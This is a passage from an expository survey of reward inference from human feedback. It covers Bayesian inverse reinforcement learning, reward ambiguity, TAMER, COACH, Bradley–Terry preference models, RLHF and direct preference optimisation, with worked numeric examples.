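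Their larger tests, in grid worlds of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells, gave both estimates the same prior and likelihood. With the correct Gaussian prior, the policy from the MAP estimate lost less value in all four comparisons, by a wide margin in one (0.16 against 2.21) and a small one in the rest. Choi and Kim describe MAP as consistently better on both value and accuracy of the rewards, but with the uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward weights in all four comparisons and its policy was better in one. In theory, the mean should have the smaller squared error. Its poor policies under the correct prior are more surprising. This may be because the simulated expert made no mistakes while the likelihood allowed for them.

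A less disputed result is that several earlier IRL methods are equivalent to MAP estimation. Choi and Kim write the likelihood as exp(β f), where f measures how well a reward function fits the demonstration, and show which f and which prior reproduce each method.

| Method | Measure of fit, f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's IRL from sampled paths | Value of the demonstrated behaviour minus the best achievable value | Uniform |
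| Maximum margin planning, without its loss term | The same difference, or a squared version | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The smallest advantage of the new policy over the expert on any feature of the task | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the implied policy and the expert's action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Log-probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

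Ramachandran and Amir add that Ng and Russell's method for a fully known optimal policy is a MAP estimate with a Laplacian prior, so a method that appears to use no prior can still have an implicit one.

### From demonstrated actions to labels

The same machinery works with evaluative feedback after one substitution. The learner replaces the probability that a person with reward R would take an action with the probability that such a person would give the observed label:

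P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π_i P(f_i | s_i, a_i, π*_R).

Here f_i is the reward, punishment or silence that followed action a_i in state s_i, and π*_R is the optimal policy for R. For each candidate reward function, the learner computes which actions are optimal, then uses a rater noise model such as SABL's to compute the probability of f_i.

Feedback differs from demonstrations in the information it carries as well as in its source. In a Boltzmann model of demonstrations, the person at the fork mistakenly takes the middle path more than twice as often as the longest one, so even mistakes carry information about values. With a constant error rate, both paths are wrong and equally likely to earn a "bad". The learner also chooses the actions, so it influences which evidence it gets. Melo and Lopes study a learner that asks for the best action in the states where its candidate rewards disagree most,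 and note that it could instead ask "Is action a optimal in state x?" A learner that acts and waits for a label is in effect asking that question.

People can also state rewards directly. Melo and Lopes let a person report a state's numerical reward, with some noise, and use the report to update the same posterior. When only the goal has a non-zero reward, most reports are zeros that fit almost every candidate reward function, and demonstrated actions are generally more informative.

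### A command as the prior

*Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, 2014) applies the substitution to a simulated robot in a house with coloured rooms. Like Peng and colleagues' virtual dog, the robot receives commands in English. Each task is a reward function that returns 1 when some condition holds, such as a particular chair being in a particular room, and 0 otherwise. The designer supplies templates ("take an object to a room", "go to a room"), which are filled in with the objects and rooms in the current house.

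A translation model connects the words to the tasks. It treats the English command as a translation of a formal description, which lists conditions such as "the object is yellow" and "the room is red". The model learns which words tend to express which conditions, starting with no information about what English words mean.

1. The trainer sets up a house and gives a command, which the translation model turns into a prior probability for every possible task.
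2. The agent computes an optimal policy for each task that has a non-zero probability.
3. It takes a step that is optimal for the most probable task.
4. The trainer rewards, punishes or does nothing, and the agent updates the probability of each task as in SABL, counting the step as correct if it was optimal for that task.
5. If another task is now the most probable, the agent switches to its policy. It returns to step 3 until the trainer ends the session.
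6. The agent retrains the translation model on the command, weighting each possible meaning by its final probability.

Suppose the command leaves three tasks open: taking a chair to the red room (50%), the green room (30%) or the blue room (20%). The agent goes west, which is optimal only for the red room, and the trainer punishes it. With an error rate of 0.1 and both silence rates at 0.7, a punishment has probability 0.03 if the step was right and 0.27 if it was wrong. The probability of red falls to 10%, while green rises to 54% and blue to 36%, so the agent turns around and heads for the green room. If its next step is optimal for green and blue but not for red, and earns a reward, red drops to about 1%. Green remains one and a half times as probable as blue, because feedback can separate them only on a step where their routes differ.

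The published test had one trainer, who was an author of the paper, and seven training commands. The first four were to go to a coloured room, and the last three were to take a chair or bag to one. The trainer rewarded and punished intermittently, and the agent's settings (the values used above) reflected that. The agent interpreted four of the seven commands correctly without any feedback, though MacGlashan and colleagues attributed one of those to luck. It then received five test commands in a new house with a purple chair and a blue bag, a combination of colours and shapes it had not seen before, and interpreted all five correctly. Three of the five, such as "go to the green room", repeated training commands word for word. The evidence that it had learned what the separate words meant therefore comes from the other two, "take the purple chair to the green room" and "take the blue bag to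 the yellow room".

In a second run the trainer could only punish, and the researchers changed the silence rates to match. The agent misread two training commands, so in the other five sessions it got no explicit feedback and had to treat silence as approval. It interpreted four of the five test commands correctly and corrected the fifth after one punishment. These results show that the method can work when the trainer knows the system and the agent's settings match the trainer's habits. MacGlashan and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave novice users to a later study.

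### What feedback cannot settle

A short list of tasks hides the main difficulty of reward inference, which is ambiguity. When any reward function is allowed, the ambiguity extends well beyond doubled or constant rewards.

Take any reward function R and any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential. Then define

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action might lead. Over a whole path the added terms cancel except for the first, so every action value in state s shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s). The best action stays the best, and the gaps between actions stay the same. Even a Boltzmann-rational person, whose mistakes depend on those gaps, behaves identically under R and R′.

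At the fork, let Φ be the value of each state under the original reward function, which gives 1 for stepping onto the food bowl. The new reward function gives −0.09 for turning into the middle path, −0.171 for turning into the longest path, and 0 for every other step, including the step onto the bowl. Watching a dog at this fork can't show whether it wants food or dislikes those two turnings. But if someone moves the bowl to the longest path, a dog that wants food will follow it, while a dog that dislikes the turnings will keep to the old route.

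According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), econometricians proved in 2002 that potentials are essentially the only ambiguity for a person who chooses in this Boltzmann-like way, if the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces. This ambiguity is still large enough to defeat the purpose of inferring a reward, because *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the person's own policy is always one of the reward functions that fit. That function rewards the learner for copying the person, so it contains no information beyond the policy.

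Labels with a constant error rate leave even more open. Their probability depends on the reward function only through its set of optimal actions, so if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions in every state, then

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

however long the record grows. The learner may become certain of the target policy, but its preference between R₁ and R₂ comes entirely from the prior.

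The prior therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the feedback. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the reward functions that fit a policy and selects among them by assuming that the true one is sparse or has a simple matrix structure. At the fork, sparsity sensibly favors the food explanation, which needs one non-zero reward, over the turnings explanation, which needs two. But it would mislead a learner whose rater dislikes many small things.

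Feedback from several environments is a better remedy when available, because moving the bowl once would have distinguished the two dogs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the transition probabilities differ enough between the training environments, the learned reward is certain to transfer, even if it remains partly ambiguous.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that reward learning has succeeded mainly in imitation and in designing rewards for training. They attribute its limited use elsewhere to the fact that more than one reward function can fit the same feedback. They propose keeping the whole set of reward functions that fit and choosing the output with the smallest worst-case error over that set. That error also shows whether the feedback is good enough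 for the intended use.

In the paper's example, a simulated person, Alice, has hidden values for a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but the six pieces of feedback are consistent with any answer between −0.62 and 1.02. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could give an error of 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers.

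This approach needs no prior over rewards, but the illustration treats the comparisons as strict constraints, so one mistaken answer could exclude Alice's true values. Lazzati and Metelli also show that when the output is itself a reward function, the most cautious choice may lie outside the set that fits the feedback. Choi and Kim's objection that the posterior mean can contradict the data therefore doesn't settle the choice between the mean and the MAP estimate, since a compromise between many candidates may fit the data worse than any of them and still be the safest choice.

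### When the best reward and the best policy disagree

Because different reward functions can imply the same policy, the most probable reward function may not imply the most probable policy. Suppose a learner has narrowed a dog owner's wishes down to three reward functions. "Reach the food" and "reach the water" each have a posterior probability of 0.3, and both imply policy A, which is to go to the corner of the kitchen where both bowls are. "Reach the toy" has a probability of 0.4 and implies policy B, which is to go to the bedroom. Policy A is therefore the most probable policy, with a probability of 0.6, even though "reach the toy" is the most probable reward function.

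The MAP estimate over rewards is the toy, so a learner that acts on it goes to the bedroom. The MAP estimate over policies is A, with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A learner that acts on the most probable reward therefore chooses the wrong policy with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for a learner that first adds up the probabilities of rewards that lead to the same policy.

The reward version also depends on how the designer writes the list. If the toy appears as two entries, "reach the red toy" and "reach the toy in the bedroom", each with probability 0.2, the most probable reward becomes food or water, although nobody's beliefs about the owner have changed. The policy version still gives A a probability of 0.6. Melo and Lopes prevent the problem by merging reward functions that have the same optimal actions before learning starts, keeping one and giving it their combined prior probability.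 MacGlashan and colleagues' agent follows the most probable task, so it can make the kitchen mistake whenever several less probable tasks require the same next step.

Merging reward functions that imply the same policy can mislead the learner if the environment changes. Once the owner moves the water to the garden, food and water imply different policies, each with a probability of 0.3, and the toy becomes the most probable choice whether the learner compares reward functions or policies. A learner that kept only "reach the food", with a probability of 0.6, would be too confident in heading for the kitchen. To transfer what it has learned, the learner should keep the reward functions separate and add up their probabilities again in each new environment.

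Neither version accounts for how much a mistake matters. If missing the toy is ten times as bad for the owner as missing food or water, going to the kitchen has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and going to the bedroom has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mean involves this kind of calculation. With labels from a constant-error rater, however, the factor of ten can only come from the prior, because multiplying all the rewards in one hypothesis by ten does not change the probability of any label.

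### A person who is still learning

Bayesian IRL assumes the person's policy stays fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what is best, such as a viewer discovering which films they like. The observer sees the viewer's choices but not how much the viewer enjoyed them.

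They first consider the case where the observer knows only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. Predicting what the person should do is easy. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an observer who always recommends the person's previous choice loses in total at most 1 more than the person does. Recovering the reward function, however, is impossible in general. Someone who picks the same film genre every time may love it and dislike the others, or may like all genres equally, and any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one of these cases.

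The other kind of person they consider makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on estimates of the rewards that improve over time. Here the observer can work backwards from how often the person chooses each option:

R(a) = (1/β) × [log p(a) − average of log p over all options] + a constant,

where p(a) is the share of choices that went to option a. In the case of the fork, shares of 63%, 26% and 11% with β = 10 give back differences of about 0.09 and 0.17 between the best path and the other two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as well. The observer has to know β and fix the total of the rewards in advance, and the guarantee starts only once the person has tried every option. It is also weak when some options are rare.

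The reward can be recovered in the second case because the person keeps making mistakes, and makes those that lose more reward less often. The proofs are about people acting rather than rating, but the same contrast holds between Boltzmann-rational raters and raters with a constant error rate.

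## The views that feedback is a numeric reward or a comment on progress

A learner cannot tell from right-or-wrong labels with a constant error rate that the middle path at the fork is nearly as good as the shortest one. A rater who can press a button several times or move a slider can convey this by praising the middle path a little less. Two well-known methods, TAMER and COACH, use this kind of numeric feedback. TAMER treats it as a reward and COACH treats it as a comment on progress, but neither infers a hidden target policy.

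### TAMER

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for winning a game may arrive hundreds of moves after the move that decided it, and the learner must work out which moves deserve the credit. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive person removes most of this problem, because the person can foresee that a move will cause trouble and object at once. Their framework, TAMER, therefore treats each signal as a complete judgment of what the learner has just done, and chooses actions based only on the next signal it predicts.

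Let H(s, a) be the number the rater tends to give for action a in state s. The learner keeps an estimate, Ĥ, and repeats three steps.

1. Add up the feedback since the last action to get a single number, h.
2. If h is not zero, move the estimate for that action by a fraction of the error, h − Ĥ(s, a).
3. Observe the new state and take the action with the highest Ĥ.

The learner doesn't update when the rater is silent, because the rater may be distracted or may have stopped training. The learner also usually doesn't need to try actions at random, because a rater who dislikes an action keeps punishing it until its predicted feedback drops below that of some other action, which the learner then tries. This fails if there are good actions the rater doesn't know about.

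The estimate only has to rank the actions correctly, so it can be far from the rater's actual numbers. Knox and Stone compute it as a weighted sum of features of the state, so praise in one state also raises the estimates in similar states.

Some tasks move too fast for a person to judge one action at a time. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it acts about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER divides each signal among the recent actions, giving each a share equal to the probability that the rater was responding to it. Knox and Stone assumed that all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If the last four actions began 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 seconds before the button press, their shares are 0%, 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%.

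TAMER's strength is that it learns something useful quickly. Nine people trained it to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their learners cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when most programs that learn from the score alone still clear almost none. The best of those programs eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but they need thousands of games. Nineteen people trained the car, and over twenty episodes it earned more total reward than two versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

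### What the size of a signal can convey

Suppose a rater gives the three paths at the fork 10, 9 and 8 points. If someone then blocks the shortest path, the learner can already choose the middle one, whereas a learner told only the right action needs more feedback. The dog owner could also use numbers to show that missing the toy matters ten times as much as missing the food.

The usual objection is that people use scales erratically. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this with 90 online workers, who watched 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100, but nobody told the workers.

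When workers rated the same clip again, those with two options repeated their rating 76.3% of the time. Those with the 0–10 scale repeated their exact score only 25.2% of the time, but they came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. Coming within two points is less likely by chance than repeating one of two labels, since random scores would do so about 40% of the time, while random choices between two labels would match 50% of the time.

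The binary figure also gives a rough value for the consistency C. Two labels for the same clip agree if both are right or both are wrong. If mistakes are independent, the agreement rate is therefore C² + (1 − C)², and 76.3% corresponds to a C of about 0.86. The true value may be lower, since a worker who makes the same mistake twice appears consistent. The mistakes were also not purely random. In the second half, 27 of the 45 workers with the scale and 15 of the 45 with two labels had significantly different patterns of feedback, although they watched the same clips.

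Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well scores and binary labels correlated with the quantities that Advise-style methods, TAMER and COACH try to estimate. They also trained a separate TAMER learner on each worker's feedback. The learners did slightly worse with raw scores, shifted so that 5 became 0, than with binary labels. When a filter called STEADY was applied to the scores, the average return was 4.22 higher than with binary labels, on a task where the return could range from −50 to 14. STEADY sorts each worker's scores into a favourable and an unfavourable group and gives more weight to scores far from the other group. The size of a signal therefore seems to contain useful information, but the learner has to work out how each person uses the scale. Yu and colleagues developed and tested the filter on the same workers' data, so the gain may be smaller with new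 raters.

### Feedback that a learner should not add up

A stricter version of the numeric view treats feedback as the reward in a Markov decision process and maximises its discounted sum. This can fail badly if the rater praises each correct step. To test whether people do this, Ho and colleagues had them train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner up and across to a house at the top right, and stay out of a garden on the other four tiles. After each step, people moved a slider between an electric shock and a few treats, with "doing nothing" in the middle.

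A dog can leave the path just before the house, cross the garden and return to the start. If its owner praises correct steps and scolds wrong ones, this six-step loop earns four praises and two scoldings, and a dog that maximises reward will repeat it forever. When 39 people rated isolated steps by different dogs, the loop earned an average of +1.20, on a scale where the largest single reward was 1. Of the 39, 36 created at least one loop with a net positive reward. Most also thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, so they hadn't assumed that scolding would outweigh praise.

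In a follow-up with 80 people, about as many created such loops when the slider offered only words (35 of 40) as when it offered physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40). *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* similarly reports that people expect harmless punishments with a clear meaning to work as well as harmful ones.

These findings count against maximising the sum of feedback, but they hardly apply to TAMER. A learner is drawn into a loop only if it will accept negative feedback now to get praise later, and TAMER considers only the next signal.

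The results also support the right-or-wrong view less than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as that view predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they hadn't misunderstood it. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or expecting the dog to learn about path tiles in general. Either way, their praise for walking the wrong way was deliberate, so a constant error rate describes it poorly.

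### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues start from how professional animal trainers work. Trainers praise a large improvement more than a small one, and praise a behaviour less once the animal has adopted it. They may also reward an imperfect action early and punish it later, when the animal can do better.

An action's advantage behaves in the same way. At the fork, the shortest path has an advantage of 0.171 for a dog that always takes the longest one. This falls to about 0.086 when the dog takes the shortest path half the time and the longest half the time, and to zero when it always takes the shortest. The middle path's advantage changes from positive to negative once the dog takes the shortest path more than about 47% of the time.

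COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the rater's number f as an estimate of the advantage. The policy depends on a set of adjustable parameters, θ, and after each signal the learner changes them by

Δθ = α × [∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)] × f.

Here ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises the action's probability most steeply, and α is a step size. Praise makes the action more probable, punishment makes it less probable, and silence leaves its probability unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for common actions having more chances to receive feedback.

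The convergence claim follows from a standard result about reinforcement learning. If f equals, on average, Q^π(s, a) minus any quantity that doesn't depend on the action, the average update is in the direction that increases expected return fastest. With suitable step sizes, the policy then settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Random errors that average to zero only slow learning down. However, the rater has to know how the learner currently behaves, and in practice can only estimate this by watching it.

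This also makes COACH hard to combine with inference about what the rater wants. It stores only its current policy, with no estimate of the target policy or the reward, so it provides no measure of uncertainty and can't compute a new policy when someone moves the food.

### The experiment with bad, alright and good dogs

People often give less praise as training goes on, but they might just be getting tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which the two views predict opposite signs for the same action. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task from earlier training, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them, and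 a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

Each worker trained one dog for three episodes, rating every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had programmed the dogs in advance, so the ratings did not change their behavior. In the first two episodes, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The table compares the ratings for the first step of the third episode with each view's predictions.

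| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Prediction if feedback marks right and wrong | Prediction if feedback marks progress | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Negative | Positive | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Negative | About zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

Most workers whose dog had been bad praised the same step that most of the other workers punished. The first group's feedback differed significantly from that of each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

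The result is a problem for the hidden-target view, because its likelihood for a target policy π*, P(f | s, a, π*), leaves out what the dog did earlier. A learner with this likelihood will wrongly treat praise for an improvement as evidence that the action is the final goal. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for the three paths at the fork, assumes an error rate of 0.1 and receives "good" three times for taking the middle path instead of the longest. It then assigns a probability of 99.7% to the middle path being the target. When the rater starts to expect more and says "bad", it takes three such signals to return to equal probabilities.

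The data don't fully support COACH either. For a dog that has been alright all along, the alright route has an advantage of zero, yet workers who saw this dog punished the route at least as severely as workers whose dog had got worse. They seem to have been comparing the route with the right answer. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, the dog improved from day to day, and after a week of perfect performance people still gave its correct steps a reward of about 0.4 on a scale up to 1. Under COACH this praise should have stopped, because no action has a positive advantage once a policy is optimal. People seem to judge both correctness and progress.

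### Can the hidden-target view be repaired?

The simplest change is to let the rater's habits vary over time. If the silence rate μ+ rises during training, SABL can account for fading praise. This doesn't explain the dog experiment, though, where people switched from punishing an action to praising it.

The target could also change over time. A rater may first want the dog to keep off the green cells and only later want the shortest route, so the learner would infer a series of targets and give recent feedback more weight than old feedback. This would also suit people who teach "stay on the path" before "go to the house". However, the learner would discount old evidence even when the rater has been consistent from the start.

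A third option is to include the learner's policy at the time, π_t, in the likelihood, which becomes P(f | s, a, π*, π_t). *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* suggests a similar extension, in which the model includes the teacher's beliefs about what the learner has learned so far. People do form such beliefs, and in Ho and colleagues' second experiment their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, though the average for day-to-day improvement was only 0.44. This option seems the most promising, but it needs more than a list of right actions. To predict praise for an improvement, the learner must know which of two wrong actions is better, which requires a reward function behind the target policy.

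### When the feedback is not the kind the learner expects

MacGlashan and colleagues compared three learners, TAMER, COACH and Q-learning, in a simulated grid with three kinds of programmed feedback. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that maximises the discounted sum of rewards.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal, penalty for forbidden cells | Learned the task | Could fail | Poor, but reasonable when feedback also affected earlier actions |
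| The same, with praise for each correct step | Failed | Best | Good |
| Advantage under the learner's current policy | Mostly poor | Never improved in 29% of runs | Best |

COACH worked with the widest range of feedback, and each learner did best with the kind it was designed for. Results on a real robot were similar. One trainer, an author of the paper, used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple ones but not the two that built on earlier lessons.

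The same trainer also got TAMER to unlearn an action by praising it. Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 3.2 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The robot correctly stays still and gets a single reward of 1. This is 2.2 less than predicted, so with a step size of 0.2 the prediction for staying still falls to 2.76, and next time the robot moves forward. Knox and Stone expected raters to raise their standards and chose a method that keeps adjusting to new feedback, but here that adjustment makes the robot abandon a correct action. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the praised action more probable.

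Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined COACH under three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward of each action, a 1 if the action matches the target policy and a 0 otherwise, and the advantage. They found that the original algorithm can settle on a poor policy under the first two because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 4 + 5 = 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH adds the rewards without discounting, gets 14 for left, and goes left.

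Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γ^t, and they prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. The proofs assume a perfectly consistent rater and allow the learner to stop at a local optimum or a saddle point. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also assumes that a learner following the target policy earns 1 at every step forever, which is false if the task ends at the goal. With γ = 0.9, a dog one step from its bowl earns 1 by eating. If it steps away and back forever, it earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. Q-learning failed for the same reason in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation, where it learned to avoid reaching the goal.

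Since no learner handles every kind of feedback well, Zhang and colleagues suggest inferring which kind the rater is giving. Bayes' rule can also do this. Suppose the shortest path at the fork is already known to be right. The learner has always taken the longest path, and the rater says "good" when it tries the middle one. A rater who marks right and wrong would say this by mistake 10% of the time. If a rater who comments on progress would say it 90% of the time, and the two kinds of rater were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 90% probability that this rater is commenting on progress.

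## The view that feedback is a noisy choice guided by reward

If raters make mistakes at a constant rate, their labels can't show which of two wrong actions is better. The labels could show this if raters made fewer mistakes when the difference in reward was larger. Jeon and colleagues make this assumption in reward-rational choice, which treats every kind of feedback as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a set of options, meaning that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward.

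### One formula for several kinds of feedback

If c is the rater's choice and ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for, then

P(c | R) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β R(ψ(c′))),

where R(ψ(c)) is the total reward of that behaviour and the sum runs over all the options c′. With β = 0 the rater picks at random, and with a very large β the rater almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that the rater's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, and otherwise treating them as being as random as possible.

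To apply the formula, a designer has to decide what the options were and which behaviour each one stands for.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Comparison | Two clips of behaviour | The clip itself |
| Approval or disapproval | "Good" or "bad" | "Good": what the learner did. "Bad": what the rater expected it to do |
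| Off switch | Switch the robot off or do nothing | Off: the robot stays where it is. Nothing: it carries on |

The learner often has to guess which options the person was choosing from. Suppose a dog owner at the fork demonstrates the middle path because they don't know that the shortest one exists. A learner that counts the shortest path among the options will take the demonstration as evidence that the owner prefers the middle path to the shortest one.

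In the approval row, "good" and "bad" stand for the same behaviour when the learner does exactly what the rater expected, so the formula makes them equally likely. But people in Ho and colleagues' experiment still rewarded a dog's correct steps after a week of perfect performance. The row also has no option for silence.

Demonstrations raise a computational problem, because the sum in the denominator covers every path the person could have taken. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show what happens if a learner leaves out the denominator. A robot arm has to find out whether a person wants it to carry a cup horizontally or vertically, and the person demonstrates the horizontal position. The reward function for "horizontal" gives lower numbers overall, so the demonstrated position scores −5 under it and about −1.6 under the reward function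 for "vertical". With β = 1 and even odds at the start, a robot that ignores the denominator gives "horizontal" a probability of only 3%. Including the denominator corrects for the difference in scale and raises the probability to 95%. When the robot can't compute the sum exactly, it can estimate it from sampled paths or replace it with its largest term, which works well if the person is very reliable.

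### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

A comparison has only two options, so its denominator has only two terms. If the clips have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the rater prefers the first with probability

exp(βR₁) / [exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βR₁) gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))] = σ(β(R₁ − R₂)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952.

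At the fork, the discounted rewards of the three paths are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. A rater with β = 10 prefers the shortest path to the middle one with probability σ(0.9), or 71%, and to the longest with probability σ(1.71), or 85%. If the rater prefers the shortest path to the middle one in 71 of 100 comparisons, the learner can infer that β times the difference in reward is about ln(71/29), or 0.9. It can't separate the two factors, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Most methods therefore set β to 1 and learn rewards that are already multiplied by the rater's actual β.

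### Preference training of language models

Companies that train chatbots use this formula on a large scale. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Train a language model on good examples of the task. The result is the reference policy, π_ref.
2. Give it a prompt x, let it write two answers, and ask a person which is better. Repeat this for many prompts.
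3. Train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r(x, y), by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all comparisons. Here y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the other one.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns high scores without moving too far from π_ref.

Step 3 is maximum likelihood estimation with the Bradley–Terry formula. It produces one reward function, with no posterior to show how uncertain it is. With little data, the estimate can be extreme. If the only evidence is one person's preference for answer A over answer B, the likelihood σ(d) keeps growing with the difference in score, d, so the maximum likelihood estimate of d is infinite. A normal prior on d with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 prevents this. The learner then maximises log σ(d) − d²/2, and the MAP estimate is about 0.40, which gives A a 60%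 chance of winning the next comparison.

Reward models have millions of adjustable weights instead of a single d, but the same reasoning applies. If the designer adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, the result is a MAP estimate for a normal prior on the weights. Without a penalty, it is a MAP estimate for a uniform prior. Either estimate is the most probable setting of the weights, but it need not correspond to the most probable reward function or policy, because many settings of the weights can produce the same scores and several reward functions can lead to the same policy.

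The limit on movement in step 4 is a different kind of regularisation. The policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and τ sets the price of moving. This penalty is not a prior over reward functions, because it applies only after training has fixed the reward model. Its solution does look like Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/τ) as the likelihood, but the result is a distribution over answers and not over hypotheses about what the rater wants.

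### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues use this solution to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), turns each comparison into evidence about a policy. The derivation has four steps.

1. The policy that maximises the expression above for a reward function r is

   π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

   where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers to x add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because there are far too many answers.

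2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

   r(x, y) = τ log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + τ log Z(x).

3. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so τ log Z(x) cancels:

   P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(τ log[π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − τ log[π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

4. The learner puts its own policy in place of π* and adjusts it to maximise the probability of the recorded comparisons.

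Suppose the reference policy gives answer A with probability 0.2 and answer B with probability 0.4. One hypothesis is that the wanted policy swaps these two probabilities, and another is that the reference policy is already right. With τ = 0.5, the rater prefers A with probability σ(0.5 × log 2 + 0.5 × log 2), or 67%, under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at first and the rater prefers A, the probability of the first rises to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.5), or 57%. DPO searches for the single policy with the highest likelihood and doesn't keep a probability for each hypothesis.

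The derivation also deals with some of the ambiguity in rewards. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the rater's choices nor the best policy, so DPO doesn't need to estimate that amount. DPO also avoids the reinforcement learning step, which makes it much simpler to implement and more stable to train, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

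However, the hidden policy in DPO differs somewhat from the target policy in Advise and SABL, which is whatever policy the rater has in mind. DPO's hidden policy is a compromise between the rater's reward and the reference policy, and the designer chooses both the reference policy and τ. The same comparisons therefore imply a different policy if the designer starts from a different language model.

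### Comparing behaviour by how far it departs from the best

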